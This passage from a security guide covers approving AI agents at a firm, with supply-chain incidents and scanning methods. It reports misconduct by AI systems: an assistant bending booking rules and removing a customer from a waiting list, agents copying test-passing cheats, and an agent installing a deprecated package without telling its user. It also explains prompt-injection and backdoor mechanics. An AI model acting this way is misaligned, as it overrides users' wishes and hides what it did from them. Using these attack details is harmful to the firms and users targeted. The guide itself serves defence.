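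Agents can also overreach by completing a task in a way the user would not have accepted. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a gym member had used to book classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo. The agency calls this specification gaming, where an agent achieves the stated goal through a loophole that defeats the goal's purpose. Its guidance on agents gives the example of an agent that must keep a system running and turns off security updates because they require restarts.

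The invoice agent could do something similar. Suppose it has been told to enter every invoice, and one arrives from a supplier that has changed its name, so the agent can't find the supplier in the firm's records. A conventional program would stop with an error, and someone in accounts would investigate. The agent might create a new supplier record and carry on, bypassing whatever checks the firm makes on new suppliers. A report that counted completed invoices would include this one as a success.

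### Bad behaviour that spreads between agents

The firm may have its own agents that read what the invoice agent writes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up cheating from each other's work. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The agents were told not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

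Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any label, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

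Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

These figures don't transfer directly to an accounts department. All the networks ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. The comparison of 44% with 2% is also weaker evidence of cause than the experiments in which Vaid changed only the label, because after the first round the cheating neighbours were not assigned at random. The copied code also solved a problem that no honest program could solve, so part of the effect may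 come from agents learning a method that works. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a large group of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. The foundation says it is unclear how strong the effect was, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

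The invoice agent's habits are most likely to spread to the firm's own agents through shared records. If it makes up a purchase order number whenever one is missing, and the accounts system accepts it, the firm's agents will find hundreds of accepted examples when they look up how to handle such invoices. Nobody has tested whether they would copy those examples, but Vaid's results make it a reasonable worry. A trial of the invoice agent on its own would not reveal the effect.

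### Which of these harms are new

Ordinary software brings many of the same dangers. Any online service that connects to a firm's email stores tokens that a thief can use, and badly written scripts overwrote files long before agents existed. A website that runs a visitor's text as a database command is also a confused deputy, although programmers know how to prevent that. ASD's ACSC therefore advises organisations to handle agents within their existing security arrangements, not as a separate discipline.

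Agents differ from conventional software mostly because the model readily acts on ordinary language. An attacker needs a flaw in the code to attack a conventional invoice program, but anyone who can write a plausible sentence can try to redirect an agent. Tool descriptions, which used to be documentation for programmers, can now change what a program does. An agent may also invent a way around an unexpected obstacle where conventional software might fail, and it may start breaking a rule after reading the work of another agent that broke it.

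Stolen tokens have done damage on a large scale, and the firm can reduce that risk with measures that security teams already understand. But the two breaches don't show that the firm should worry mainly about older dangers like this one, because attacks that are easier to detect are more likely to become known. The Drift intruder left logins from unfamiliar addresses, which investigators could search for in hundreds of companies' records. A successful prompt injection against the invoice agent would leave an ordinary entry by an authorised account, and the firm might discover it only when Hartley Paper asked why it hadn't been paid.

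## Listing what is in use and deciding how closely to check it

Vercel lost data through an AI product it had never bought, so there was no purchase to review. The firm of 400 could be in the same position. Before it decides on the invoice agent and the PDF skill, it needs to find out which agents, skills and MCP servers its staff already use.

### Where to look

No single search finds everything, so the firm has to combine several.

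| Where to look | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens granted in the email, file and accounts systems | Hosted agents and remote MCP servers, with their permissions | Keys that staff copied into a program by hand; personal accounts |
| Configuration files on laptops | Installed agents and local MCP servers, even when they aren't running | Home-made scripts; agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers |
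| Browser and editor extensions | Assistants added to a browser or a programmer's editor | AI features built into software the firm already approved |
| Network logs | Connections to known AI companies | Which program made the connection; laptops used elsewhere; models that run on the laptop itself |
| Expense claims | Subscriptions that staff paid for | Anything free, including the PDF skill |

The token list is the best place to start because it covers products that can reach the firm's data from outside. Most agents arrived through such grants, "one consent screen at a time", without a security review, according to a report by the security company Reco described in Tech News Vision's *Invisible AI Agents Creating New Enterprise Security Risks* (2026). The list gives each application's name and permissions but usually doesn't show whether an AI model decides how to use them, so someone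 has to look up the unfamiliar names. The keys it leaves out can be very important, because Okta, which sells login systems, found in its *Threat Research* that the most common ways of connecting agents to company systems expose highly privileged secrets.

On laptops, many agents list their MCP servers in a settings file at a known location. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the locations for several products. For example, the programming tool Cursor uses `.cursor/mcp.json` in the user's home folder. Some agents also read a settings file inside each project, which a search of the standard locations would miss. The PDF skill may not appear in any settings file, but the firm can search its laptops for files named SKILL.md.

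Looking for programs that behave like agents is less reliable, because an ordinary program that installs software also keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands. Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows computer with 12 agents they had written, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads. Some of the ordinary workloads behaved exactly like an agent but contacted a service unrelated to AI, and two detection rules based on behaviour alone flagged all of them. The researchers' own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs.

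When an agent ran only occasionally, the detector caught it in about one scan in three. Hourly scans would have a 96% chance of finding such an agent within eight hours, if the scans were independent.

### How much unapproved use to expect

Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% avoided revealing when they had used it. A firm that asks its staff what they use will probably get fuller answers if it promises not to punish anyone for them.

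In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees by the careers site Resume Now, 76% said they used AI tools they had found themselves, according to Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026). Many of them may not have broken any rule, since 41% said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance. The same article quotes an Okta executive who says 52% of workers use unapproved AI tools.

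These surveys asked about AI tools in general. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists drafting documents, reviewing code and preparing presentations among the uses people report, all of which a chatbot can do. An employee exposes more by connecting an agent to a mailbox than by pasting one contract into a chatbot, because the agent gets access to the whole mailbox.

There is less evidence about agents themselves. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, which found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server. The share is presumably much lower among accountants. The same vendor reports that security teams see only about a third of the AI in their organisations. It studied its own customers, who may have bought its product because they suspected they had a problem.

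### Old servers that agents install from memory

AI agents sometimes install products that no employee chose. Glow Labs, a security company's research team, read transcripts of real sessions with AI programming agents and found agents installing MCP servers that their makers no longer support. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, gives the example of a developer who asked an agent to set up "a GitHub MCP". GitHub maintains its own server, but the agent installed an old example server from Anthropic. The maintainers archived that server in May 2025 and no longer fix it.

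In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the figures don't measure how often agents make this mistake. The pattern appeared in five products and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

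Since July 2025, people and programs have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times from npm, a large public software registry. The number of affected computers is probably far smaller. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make that server run any command on the machine, even though the developer approved only browsing. Zorz reports no known attacks that use the flaw, but the maintainers won't fix it.

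Ordinary security checks tend to miss these servers. The agent starts one with npx, a command that fetches and runs a package in one step, so the server never appears among the installed applications or in a project's list of components. The flaws have no entries in the public catalogue that vulnerability scanners use. The firm would have to take the package names from its laptops' configuration files and look each one up.

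Telling the agent to check first isn't enough. In one session, an agent looked up a package, found that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. The makers of programming agents could block deprecated servers, but Glow's Nadav Claude Cohen points out that this would work only if they all did it.

### What to record

Each product the firm finds or approves needs an entry in an inventory. The entries for the two requests might look like this:

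| Field | Invoice agent | PDF skill |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The vendor's current service, as of the approval date | The copy downloaded on the approval date |
| Publisher and operator | The vendor | An unknown author; runs on the analyst's laptop |
| Owner | The accounts manager, by name | The analyst, by name |
| Purpose | Enter supplier invoices | Extract tables from published reports |
| What it can read | The shared mailbox and supplier records | Everything the analyst can open |
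| Outside text it reads | Any email sent to the mailbox | Any PDF she gives it |
| What it can change or send | Entries in the accounts system | Her files; data sent over the internet |
| How to stop it | Cancel both access tokens | Delete the folder and stop any running script |
| Next review | In three months | In six months |

An agent's purpose and its access need separate rows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there. If the agent's purpose is to enter invoices but its token also permits changes to bank details, the entry shows the mismatch.

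The owner confirms that the product is still needed and answers for it when something goes wrong. If the owner leaves, a colleague takes over the entry or the firm removes the product. Owners shouldn't set the level of access alone, particularly if they are senior. In a survey reported in Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls.

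An inventory goes out of date quickly. ASD's ACSC recommends regularly comparing it with the agents that are actually running and denying access to any that aren't listed. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show why removal matters. Let *X* be the number of unapproved scripts, servers and automations in an organisation, and *A* the number of employees using unapproved agents. Each of those employees creates *ρ* new items a month. A share *φ* of the items are themselves agents, each of which creates *σ* more a month, and the organisation retires a share *δ*. Next month's total is then:

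(1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X* + *ρA*

If *σφ* is greater than *δ*, the total grows exponentially. With the researchers' illustrative numbers, raising monthly retirement from 5% to 15% stops this growth, but the total still settles at ten items per employee, or 4,000 for a firm of 400. Nobody has measured *σ*, so the model can't predict the total at a real firm. It does suggest that the firm should also limit what agents can install, because removing items afterwards may still leave many in place.

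### Sorting by consequences

The firm can usually work out how much harm each product could do, even though it can't tell which are malicious until it checks them. The potential harm depends on what the product can read, what outside text reaches it, what it can change or send, and whether anyone can undo its actions. ASD's ACSC advises classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A clerk can delete a mistaken accounting entry, but the firm may never recover a payment to a thief, and it can't take back a copied customer list.

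Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns some of these questions into a simple count. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (for example, alter records or files) or communicate externally.

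An agent that needs all three should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta drew on Willison's three-part test for data theft and on a 2019 rule for Google's Chromium browser project. Under the Chromium rule, quoted in Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025), programmers may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

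The invoice agent has all three of Meta's properties: strangers can email it, it can see the firm's accounts, and it can change them. The firm could block strangers by accepting email only from known suppliers, but an attacker who had taken over Hartley Paper's mailbox would still get through. Hiding the accounts from the agent would mean running it on invented ones, which is useful only for a trial. The most practical choice is to have the agent draft entries for a clerk to approve, so that it can't change the accounts on its own.

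*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) welcomes Meta's rule because it covers harmful changes as well as data theft, so the rule would flag the Hartley fraud. It also cites research in which attackers who could adapt their methods got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Limiting what an agent can do is therefore safer than relying on a filter with a good published score.

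Willison soon found a flaw in the rule, and added to his post that Meta's diagram wrongly marks the combination of A and C as safe. Suppose an agent reads enquiries from the public and can cancel site visits, but sees nothing confidential. A stranger could still get it to cancel every visit. Meta could reply that the booking system is a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties. But then almost any system worth changing would count as sensitive, and an agent with A and C would almost always have B too.

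The rule also counts properties within a single session, but text can outlast a session. The invoice agent might copy a hidden sentence from an email into a supplier's notes, then read it weeks later in a session that seems to involve only the firm's own records. The firm should therefore continue to treat text from outside as outside text after it has been stored.

Human approval has limits too. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning without thinking. At 500 invoices a month, a clerk would approve about 24 entries each working day, nearly all of them correct. Meta also says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent with all three properties clearly needs close attention, but having only two doesn't count as passing a check.

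### Three levels of checking

The firm could sort its products into three levels, placing each at the highest level whose description fits. The times are rough estimates of staff effort.

| Level | When it applies | What the firm does | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | The product reaches only public or unimportant data, can't send anything out, and makes changes that are easy to undo | Records it, checks the publisher and scans any files automatically | Half an hour |
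| Standard | It reaches one person's confidential files, or changes records that the firm can restore | Also reads the files or the vendor's documents, and tests the product in isolation | Three hours |
| Full | It can affect payments, reach confidential data about many people, or do serious harm that nobody can undo | Also runs a supervised trial, seeks outside assessments and sets up limits and alerts | One week |

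The invoice agent needs a full check because its entries lead to payments. It would still need one if the firm removed the agent's permission to edit supplier records, because the agent could still enter a false invoice that the firm then pays.

The PDF skill needs a standard check if it runs on the analyst's laptop under her login. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a single approval gave a skill lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections, with no further prompts. The firm therefore has to consider everything the analyst can open, even if she intends to use the skill only on published reports. A light check would be enough if the firm confined the skill to a folder of published reports and blocked its internet access. The same skill would need a full check on the payroll computer.

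Sorting saves a great deal of work. Suppose the firm receives 400 requests every three months, of which 320 need a light check, 70 a standard one and ten a full one. The checks would take 720 hours, or about one and a half people working full time on a 35-hour week. Giving every product a full check would take about 31 people. The real workload should be smaller, because several employees will often want the same product and can choose it from a list of approved products.

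### Whether to refuse by default

The ASD's ACSC guidance comes from cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It advises that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and suggests considering whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped before giving it to an agent. Taken literally, the advice rules out the invoice agent, which handles bank details and affects payments. But the guidance also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which suggests that the agencies expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

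Opponents of refusing products argue that it drives staff to use them in secret. Harish Peri, the Okta executive who gave the 52% figure, says outright bans tend to backfire. Okta sells products for managing access to AI tools, so it has an interest in companies permitting AI under supervision. Canale and Soulis also argue that blocking agents without being able to see them pushes people towards less visible channels. Their detector shows users a notice instead of blocking anything.

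The evidence for this argument is weak. The survey of 48,000 people shows that many employees break AI policies and hide their use, but it doesn't compare firms that ban AI with firms that allow it. Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model in which banning AI barely changes the risk, but that result depends on the model's assumptions about how employees respond.

The Resume Now survey suggests that supplying tools doesn't solve the problem either. In it, 52% of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, which leaves 48% with something better. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of that 48%, or 24% of all respondents, still used tools they had found themselves. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) also reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month.

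The agencies' case is stronger for agents than for chatbots, because a firm can more easily enforce a refusal to allow an agent. It can't stop an employee from typing a question into a chatbot on her own phone. But a hosted agent needs an access token to reach the firm's systems, and the firm can require an administrator to approve every token. That requirement would have blocked the sign-up that led to the Vercel breach, but a written ban might not have. Agents on laptops are harder to control because they can use the employee's own login, so the firm would also have to restrict what people install.

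A sensible default for the firm is to block new tokens and installations until someone has checked the product, and to do light checks within a day. It could let the invoice agent draft entries for a clerk to approve, and add permissions only after a successful trial, since the agencies advise increasing access in phases. Even this would go further than they advise for sensitive tasks, so the firm should first compare the agent with ordinary invoice software. The analyst needs a quick answer about her skill, because if she has to wait a month, she can upload her PDFs to a free website instead.

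## Checking who publishes and who operates it

Even a light check includes the publisher. The firm needs to find out who wrote the product, who runs it, whether the copy on offer is theirs, and whether anyone will take responsibility if it does harm. Provenance is evidence of who made a product and that nobody altered it before it reached the user. A famous name on a listing doesn't provide that evidence. In October 2026, for example, programmers who installed Anthropic's official extension from a well-known marketplace received a copy that an intruder had altered.

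### Accounts and namespaces

Most registries show which account published a product, which proves only that someone had that account's login. In February, Snyk (2026), which sells security products, found that anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub without a signature or a security review. One publisher was responsible for more than 40 malicious skills. Removing an account may not stop its owner for long, because Snyk also saw malicious skills reappear under new author names.

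An old account with a good record is better evidence, unless its owner has lost control of it. The Eclipse Foundation runs Open VSX, a public registry of extensions for code editors. Its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) reports that some developers had accidentally left their publishing tokens in public code, where anyone could find them and use them to publish under the developers' names.

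A namespace is the part of a product's name that identifies its publisher, such as "anthropic" in "anthropic.claude-code". A registry verifies a namespace by checking that the applicant controls the matching organisation's account or web domain. This stops strangers from using that name in the registry, but not a similar one. Snyk found malicious skills called "clawhud" and "clawhub1", which a hurried user could mistake for ClawHub's own.

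The same name can also belong to different people in different registries. Several AI code editors are modified versions of Microsoft's VS Code, and they recommended extensions under names that nobody had claimed on Open VSX. The security company Koi published a placeholder under one of these names, and users installed it more than 500 times, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* reports that the Eclipse Foundation quickly verified the names Koi had flagged.

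A post on Cursor's user forum, *Flawed extension scanning*, reports a real incident involving the weakness that Koi demonstrated. Cursor replaced an extension the user had from an earlier VS Code installation with one of the same name from Open VSX, where a stranger had claimed the namespace. The user says the new code sent data to an outside website. The post is one person's account of the incident.

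### Source code and signatures

Many listings link to a source repository, where a reviewer can read the code and see who changed it and when. The link proves little, since anyone can link to any repository and the listed package may contain different code. A link from the maker's own website to the listing is much stronger evidence, because an impostor would have had to break into the website to add it.

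A digital signature ties a file to a publisher more closely. It works in three steps:

1. The publisher's computer reduces the file to a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a private key that only the publisher should have.
3. The user's computer calculates the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature, using the publisher's public key.

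If the signature check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly these contents. This doesn't prove that the signer meant well, since a thief can sign a password stealer with his own key and it will pass. The user also needs a reliable way to learn whose key it is. Some marketplaces sign everything they distribute, so their signature shows only that a file came from the marketplace.

### The altered Claude Code extension

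The extension lets programmers use Claude Code inside a code editor. Cursor's marketplace takes extensions from Open VSX and serves them from a cache, a store of saved copies. On 29 October 2026, an intruder placed altered copies of the extension directly in that cache.

The break-in began at another company, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a supplier with which it shared records of coding sessions for training models. Fireworks exposed the key, and the intruder used it to copy the records. A few still contained credentials, which the intruder used to get into some of the business tools Cursor used. The intruder found more credentials there, including some that users had sent to Cursor's support team, much as Cloudflare's customers had pasted tokens into support requests. One of the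 stolen credentials gave access to the cache.

OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the intruder added 66 lines to the start of one file and changed nothing else, so the extension still worked. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It collected details of the computer, including the names (but not the values) of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. It also added the intruder's key to the list of keys allowed to log in remotely, and tried to open a connection through which the intruder could log in.

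On most computers the intruder still couldn't log in. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) also identifies a mistake in the Mac version. The code checked whether remote login was off, got an error message, and continued as if remote login were already on. Neither obstacle protected Macs that already had remote login enabled.

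The marketplace served the altered copies for about 11 hours, from 09:27 to 20:35 UK time. Cursor says at most 5,000 users received them. Heaton (2026) points out in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* that editors update extensions in the background, so many of those users probably didn't choose to install anything that day.

Hall's company, Phorion, says it discovered the backdoor. Phorion sells software that watches for suspicious activity on Macs, so it may have detected the code running on a customer's computer, though Hall doesn't describe the discovery. Cursor removed the extension, then closed the whole marketplace while it checked its other extensions. By 30 October, Anthropic had published a clean version, 2.1.314, on Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized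 with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026).

The trusted name misled investigators as well as users. OpenSourceMalware at first reported that the hostile version was on Open VSX. It named the Anthropic employee who owned the listing there, but said it didn't know whether anyone had compromised him. Cursor later investigated and found that Open VSX had never held the hostile version.

A firm that checked the extension's publisher, namespace and source repository that day would have found nothing wrong, because all three belonged to the genuine product. To detect the change, the firm would have needed to check the copy itself, for example by comparing its fingerprint with that of the same version from another source. Heaton reports that the altered versions never appeared on Microsoft's marketplace. A signature would also have exposed the change if Anthropic alone held the key and the editor refused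 to load a file that failed the check.

The case also shows why it helps to know who operates a tool. Cursor could work out who might have received the extension, contact them, and supply scripts to remove the backdoor. Where credentials had leaked from its systems, it sent team administrators a list of the keys to replace. This didn't undo the harm, but the victims of an anonymous publisher would have had to discover the problem themselves.

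### Who runs a remote server

For a remote MCP server, the firm has a web address but no file to compare. The most direct evidence of who operates the server is control of the domain in that address. An operator can prove control by adding a code from the registry to the domain's public records. The official MCP Registry accepts this kind of proof for names that include a domain. But this proves control only on the day of the check, because domains expire and change hands.

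OX Security, which sells security products, examined 15,465 server listings in five registries and described the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article it contributed to The Hacker News. The listings led to only 5,095 distinct hostnames, the part of a web address that identifies a machine or service. About 117 of these (2.3%) no longer resolved, so a computer looking them up got no address to connect to.

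Six of the hostnames were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would take over an established name, along with requests from any agent still set up to use it. Those requests might contain the firm's data, and the buyer could reply with prompt injections. Only about one hostname in 850 was at risk this way, so most dead listings are merely useless. The true share of dead listings is probably higher than 2.3%, because a name can still resolve after its owner has switched off the server.

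OX also found that 15.6% of hostnames resolved to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. That percentage is less useful to a British firm, which might prefer a server in Britain or Ireland to one in Virginia. Another 0.45%, or about 23, used services that make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet, so some servers probably run in people's homes and stop working when the owner switches off the computer.

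An address shows only where a request goes first. The machine there can forward the data to another country, and OX points out that an operator can start with an American address and redirect the traffic later. The firm therefore needs a contract that names the permitted locations for confidential data.

OX concludes that MCP marketplaces have "no guardrails and no review". The article advertises a longer report and a webinar, and OX benefits if readers worry. Its counts of hostnames and locations are useful, but they don't show how many servers are malicious. A server's location, whether Russia or London, doesn't show whether it steals the data it receives.

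Published source code doesn't settle the question either, because an operator can put clean code on GitHub and run something else, perhaps the same program with one extra line that keeps a copy of every request. The firm sees only the tool descriptions and responses, which would be identical. A valid signature on the published code wouldn't help, because the operator doesn't have to run that code. If the server doesn't depend on the operator's data, the firm can avoid the problem by running the published code on a machine it controls.

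Skills can have a similar gap. Snyk found that 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub fetched outside content when they ran and acted on it. A reviewer could confirm who wrote such a skill and read every file in it, but still not know what it would do later, because the outside content could change.

### Subcontractors and the model provider

The company that sells a hosted agent rarely runs all of it. The invoice agent's vendor might rent servers from a cloud company, send attachments to a text recognition service, and pass the result to a model provider. Each could receive the contents of the firm's invoices. The firm should ask the vendor for a list of these companies, and ask what data each one receives, how long it keeps the data, and whether it may use the data to train models.

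The list shows only what the vendor has declared, but the firm can enforce a declaration that is in a contract. The list also lets the firm find out quickly whether it is affected when one of the companies reports a breach. The terms can matter a great deal, as they did in the Cursor case. Customers could do nothing about the supplier's mistake, but those who had turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that prevents Cursor from using their work for training, kept their prompts and code out of the records stolen through Fireworks.

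### Stars, downloads and reviews

People often judge a product by its popularity when they know nothing about its maker. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the security company Apiiro's findings on a malicious GitHub operation that exploited this habit. The operation published MCP servers that posed as tools for checking a trader's volume and points on two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster.

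A user had to download one of these servers and connect an agent to it. The hostile code ran as soon as the agent started the server, before the agent called any tool, so a request to approve the first call would have come too late. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the server fetched its hidden program about 18 seconds after starting. It installed one program that stole data and another that watched for copied cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with the attackers' own. The attackers' addresses received about $49,900, although Apiiro doesn't know how much of that came from victims.

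The operation's repositories looked busy and well liked, but a bot had made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded changes. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, and 1,222 (93%) looked as if someone had created them in batches. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run.

This kind of popularity is easy to fake. GitHub accounts are free, and a program making one change a minute would need about 18 days to produce all those changes. A script can inflate download counts just as easily by fetching the same package repeatedly. Chidambaram and colleagues' filter for active MCP projects relied partly on stars, so it could easily have let a fake project through.

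Even genuine popularity can mislead. Real people installed Koi's placeholder, but many were probably just following their editor's recommendation. Reviews mostly show whether a product does its job. If the PDF skill extracted tables correctly while copying the analyst's files to a stranger, she would still have good reason to give it five stars.

Popularity does have one benefit, which is that more people might notice a problem. Cursor's marketplace carried the altered Claude Code extension for 11 hours. The wallets linked to the fake servers received their first payments in February, nine months before Apiiro's report, although another researcher had described an earlier campaign by the same operation in April. Two cases can't establish a rule, and early users of a popular product are still at risk until someone notices a problem. The firm should give little weight to a star count, which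 is much easier to fake than a named customer who confirms by telephone that it has used the product for a year.

Starting from a company's own website is also safer than searching for a product by description. A trader who followed links from Lighter's website would have been much less likely to reach the fake server. If the website listed no MCP server, the trader would have had a good reason to stop.

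### The invoice agent and the PDF skill

Suppose the firm carries out these checks on both products and gets the following results.

| Check | Invoice agent | PDF skill |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher account | A company in the public register, with named directors | A three-year-old GitHub account with no real name |
| Namespace | The email service has verified the company's name | The registry doesn't verify names |
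| Source repository | None open to the public | Public, but newer than the registry's copy |
| Signature | Not applicable, because the firm receives no file | None |
| Domain | The company's own, and the same one receives the access tokens | Not applicable |
| Hosting location | Ireland, according to the contract | The analyst's laptop |
| Subcontractors and model provider | A cloud company, a text recognition service and a model provider, all named | None beyond those of the agent that loads the skill |
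| Who answers for harm | The company, up to a limit in the contract | Nobody |

The invoice agent does well on these checks, which matters because the firm can't inspect its code. The firm should still call the vendor, on a number it found independently, to confirm that the offer came from there. It should also ask the vendor to agree to report any breach within a fixed number of hours, since Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft only six days after losing its data. The vendor's promise to pay for losses is limited by what it can afford, and a small company that held tokens for hundreds of clients might not survive a large theft.

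None of the results show that the agent resists prompt injection or that its tokens are secure. Salesloft was an established company with a known address, so customers who checked its identity would have found nothing to worry about.

The PDF skill does badly on almost every row, but the firm can read everything in the folder, so the author's anonymity matters less as long as somebody does read it. The firm should first find out why the registry's copy differs from the repository. The difference may be harmless, because some registries collect skills from GitHub automatically and fall behind. The analyst should take the skill directly from the repository and record that copy's fingerprint, so that everyone at the firm examines and installs the same files.

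### Whether identity checks shut out newcomers

Large vendors pass identity checks easily because they have registered companies, verified names, lawyers and customers willing to give references. An honest programmer who published her first tool last week may have none of these. A firm that requires them will turn her away and may buy a worse product from someone better known. The requirement may also add little safety, since the thefts at Salesloft and Cursor both reached customers through established companies. If every firm had the same requirement, new developers could never build the record they need to meet it.

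Small publishers can pass many of these checks. A domain costs a few dollars a year, and a programmer can sign her work and link her website to her repository in an afternoon. She doesn't need to reveal her name. If she signs every version with the same key, users can tell that a new version comes from the same person as the one they trusted, unless somebody has stolen the key.

Unfortunately, a criminal can also do all of this in an afternoon. The easier a check is for an honest newcomer, the less it distinguishes her from a dishonest one. Easy checks are still good at preventing impersonation, because a stranger who signs with his own key can't pass for someone whose key the firm already knows. But they can't show that a new publisher means well. Newcomers lack the evidence that would help, such as years of honest work or enough money to pay for damage.

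The firm can use other evidence to make up for a missing record. For a skill or a local MCP server, it can read the files and limit what the program can reach, so it needs to check an unknown author's work more closely but doesn't have to refuse it. This takes time, and a busy reviewer will be tempted to choose the famous product instead.

A new vendor of a hosted agent is harder to accommodate, because the firm has to rely on the vendor's own account of what happens on the vendor's servers. If a two-person company offered a better invoice agent, the firm could try it first on invented invoices, then connect it to a separate mailbox containing only a few suppliers' invoices and have a clerk enter the results by hand. The company could then begin to build a record without yet having a token for the firm's accounts system.

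## Scanning the contents before installation

The firm now has the PDF skill's complete folder from the author's repository. Somebody should read it, but the firm can run a static scan first. The scan automatically checks the files and instructions without running them. It takes little time and can point a reader to the lines that matter. The firm has no files to scan for the invoice agent. With a remote MCP server, the firm can at least scan the tool descriptions for hidden instructions.

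### Three kinds of static scan

The oldest kind of scan looks for known malware. An antivirus engine compares each file with signatures, which are fingerprints or fragments of malware that someone has already analysed. Reputation services check whether anyone has linked a web address in the files to earlier attacks. VirusTotal, which ClawHub uses, collects the results of about 70 such engines and services. It could recognise a known password stealer in the PDF skill's folder regardless of the skill's description. It is much less likely to flag a malicious script written last week, or an English sentence telling the agent to send files to a stranger.

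The second kind of scan searches the files for patterns that often accompany harm, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. More elaborate scans follow data through a program, from the line that reads a password to the line that sends something over the internet. On ClawHub, the most common findings were risky ways of running commands (1,428 skills), access to passwords in the computer's settings (1,298), and passwords or keys left in the files (1,219). These scans can't tell a password backup tool from a password stealer, because the patterns don't show what the code is for.

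The third kind of scanner gives the skill to an AI model and asks what the skill would lead an agent to do. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines this with pattern rules and produces a score and a list of warnings, for example that a skill has more access than its task needs. A model can notice a harmful instruction that contains no suspicious code, such as one to include the user's passwords in a summary. But it can also give different answers about the same files. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their AI classifier three times on the same skills and got identical verdicts for 94.5% of them.

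| Kind of scan | What it examines | What it finds best | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus signatures and reputation | Files and web addresses | Known malware | Instructions that misuse an agent; excessive access |
| Code patterns | Code and text | Dangerous commands; exposed passwords | Whether an action suits the skill's purpose |
| AI model reading the instructions | Instructions, description and declared access | Excessive access; misleading descriptions | Code it doesn't receive; whether a file is known malware |

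Scanning a skill before installation does not show what it does when it runs or what it will download later. Skill authors who know how a scanner works can also evade it.

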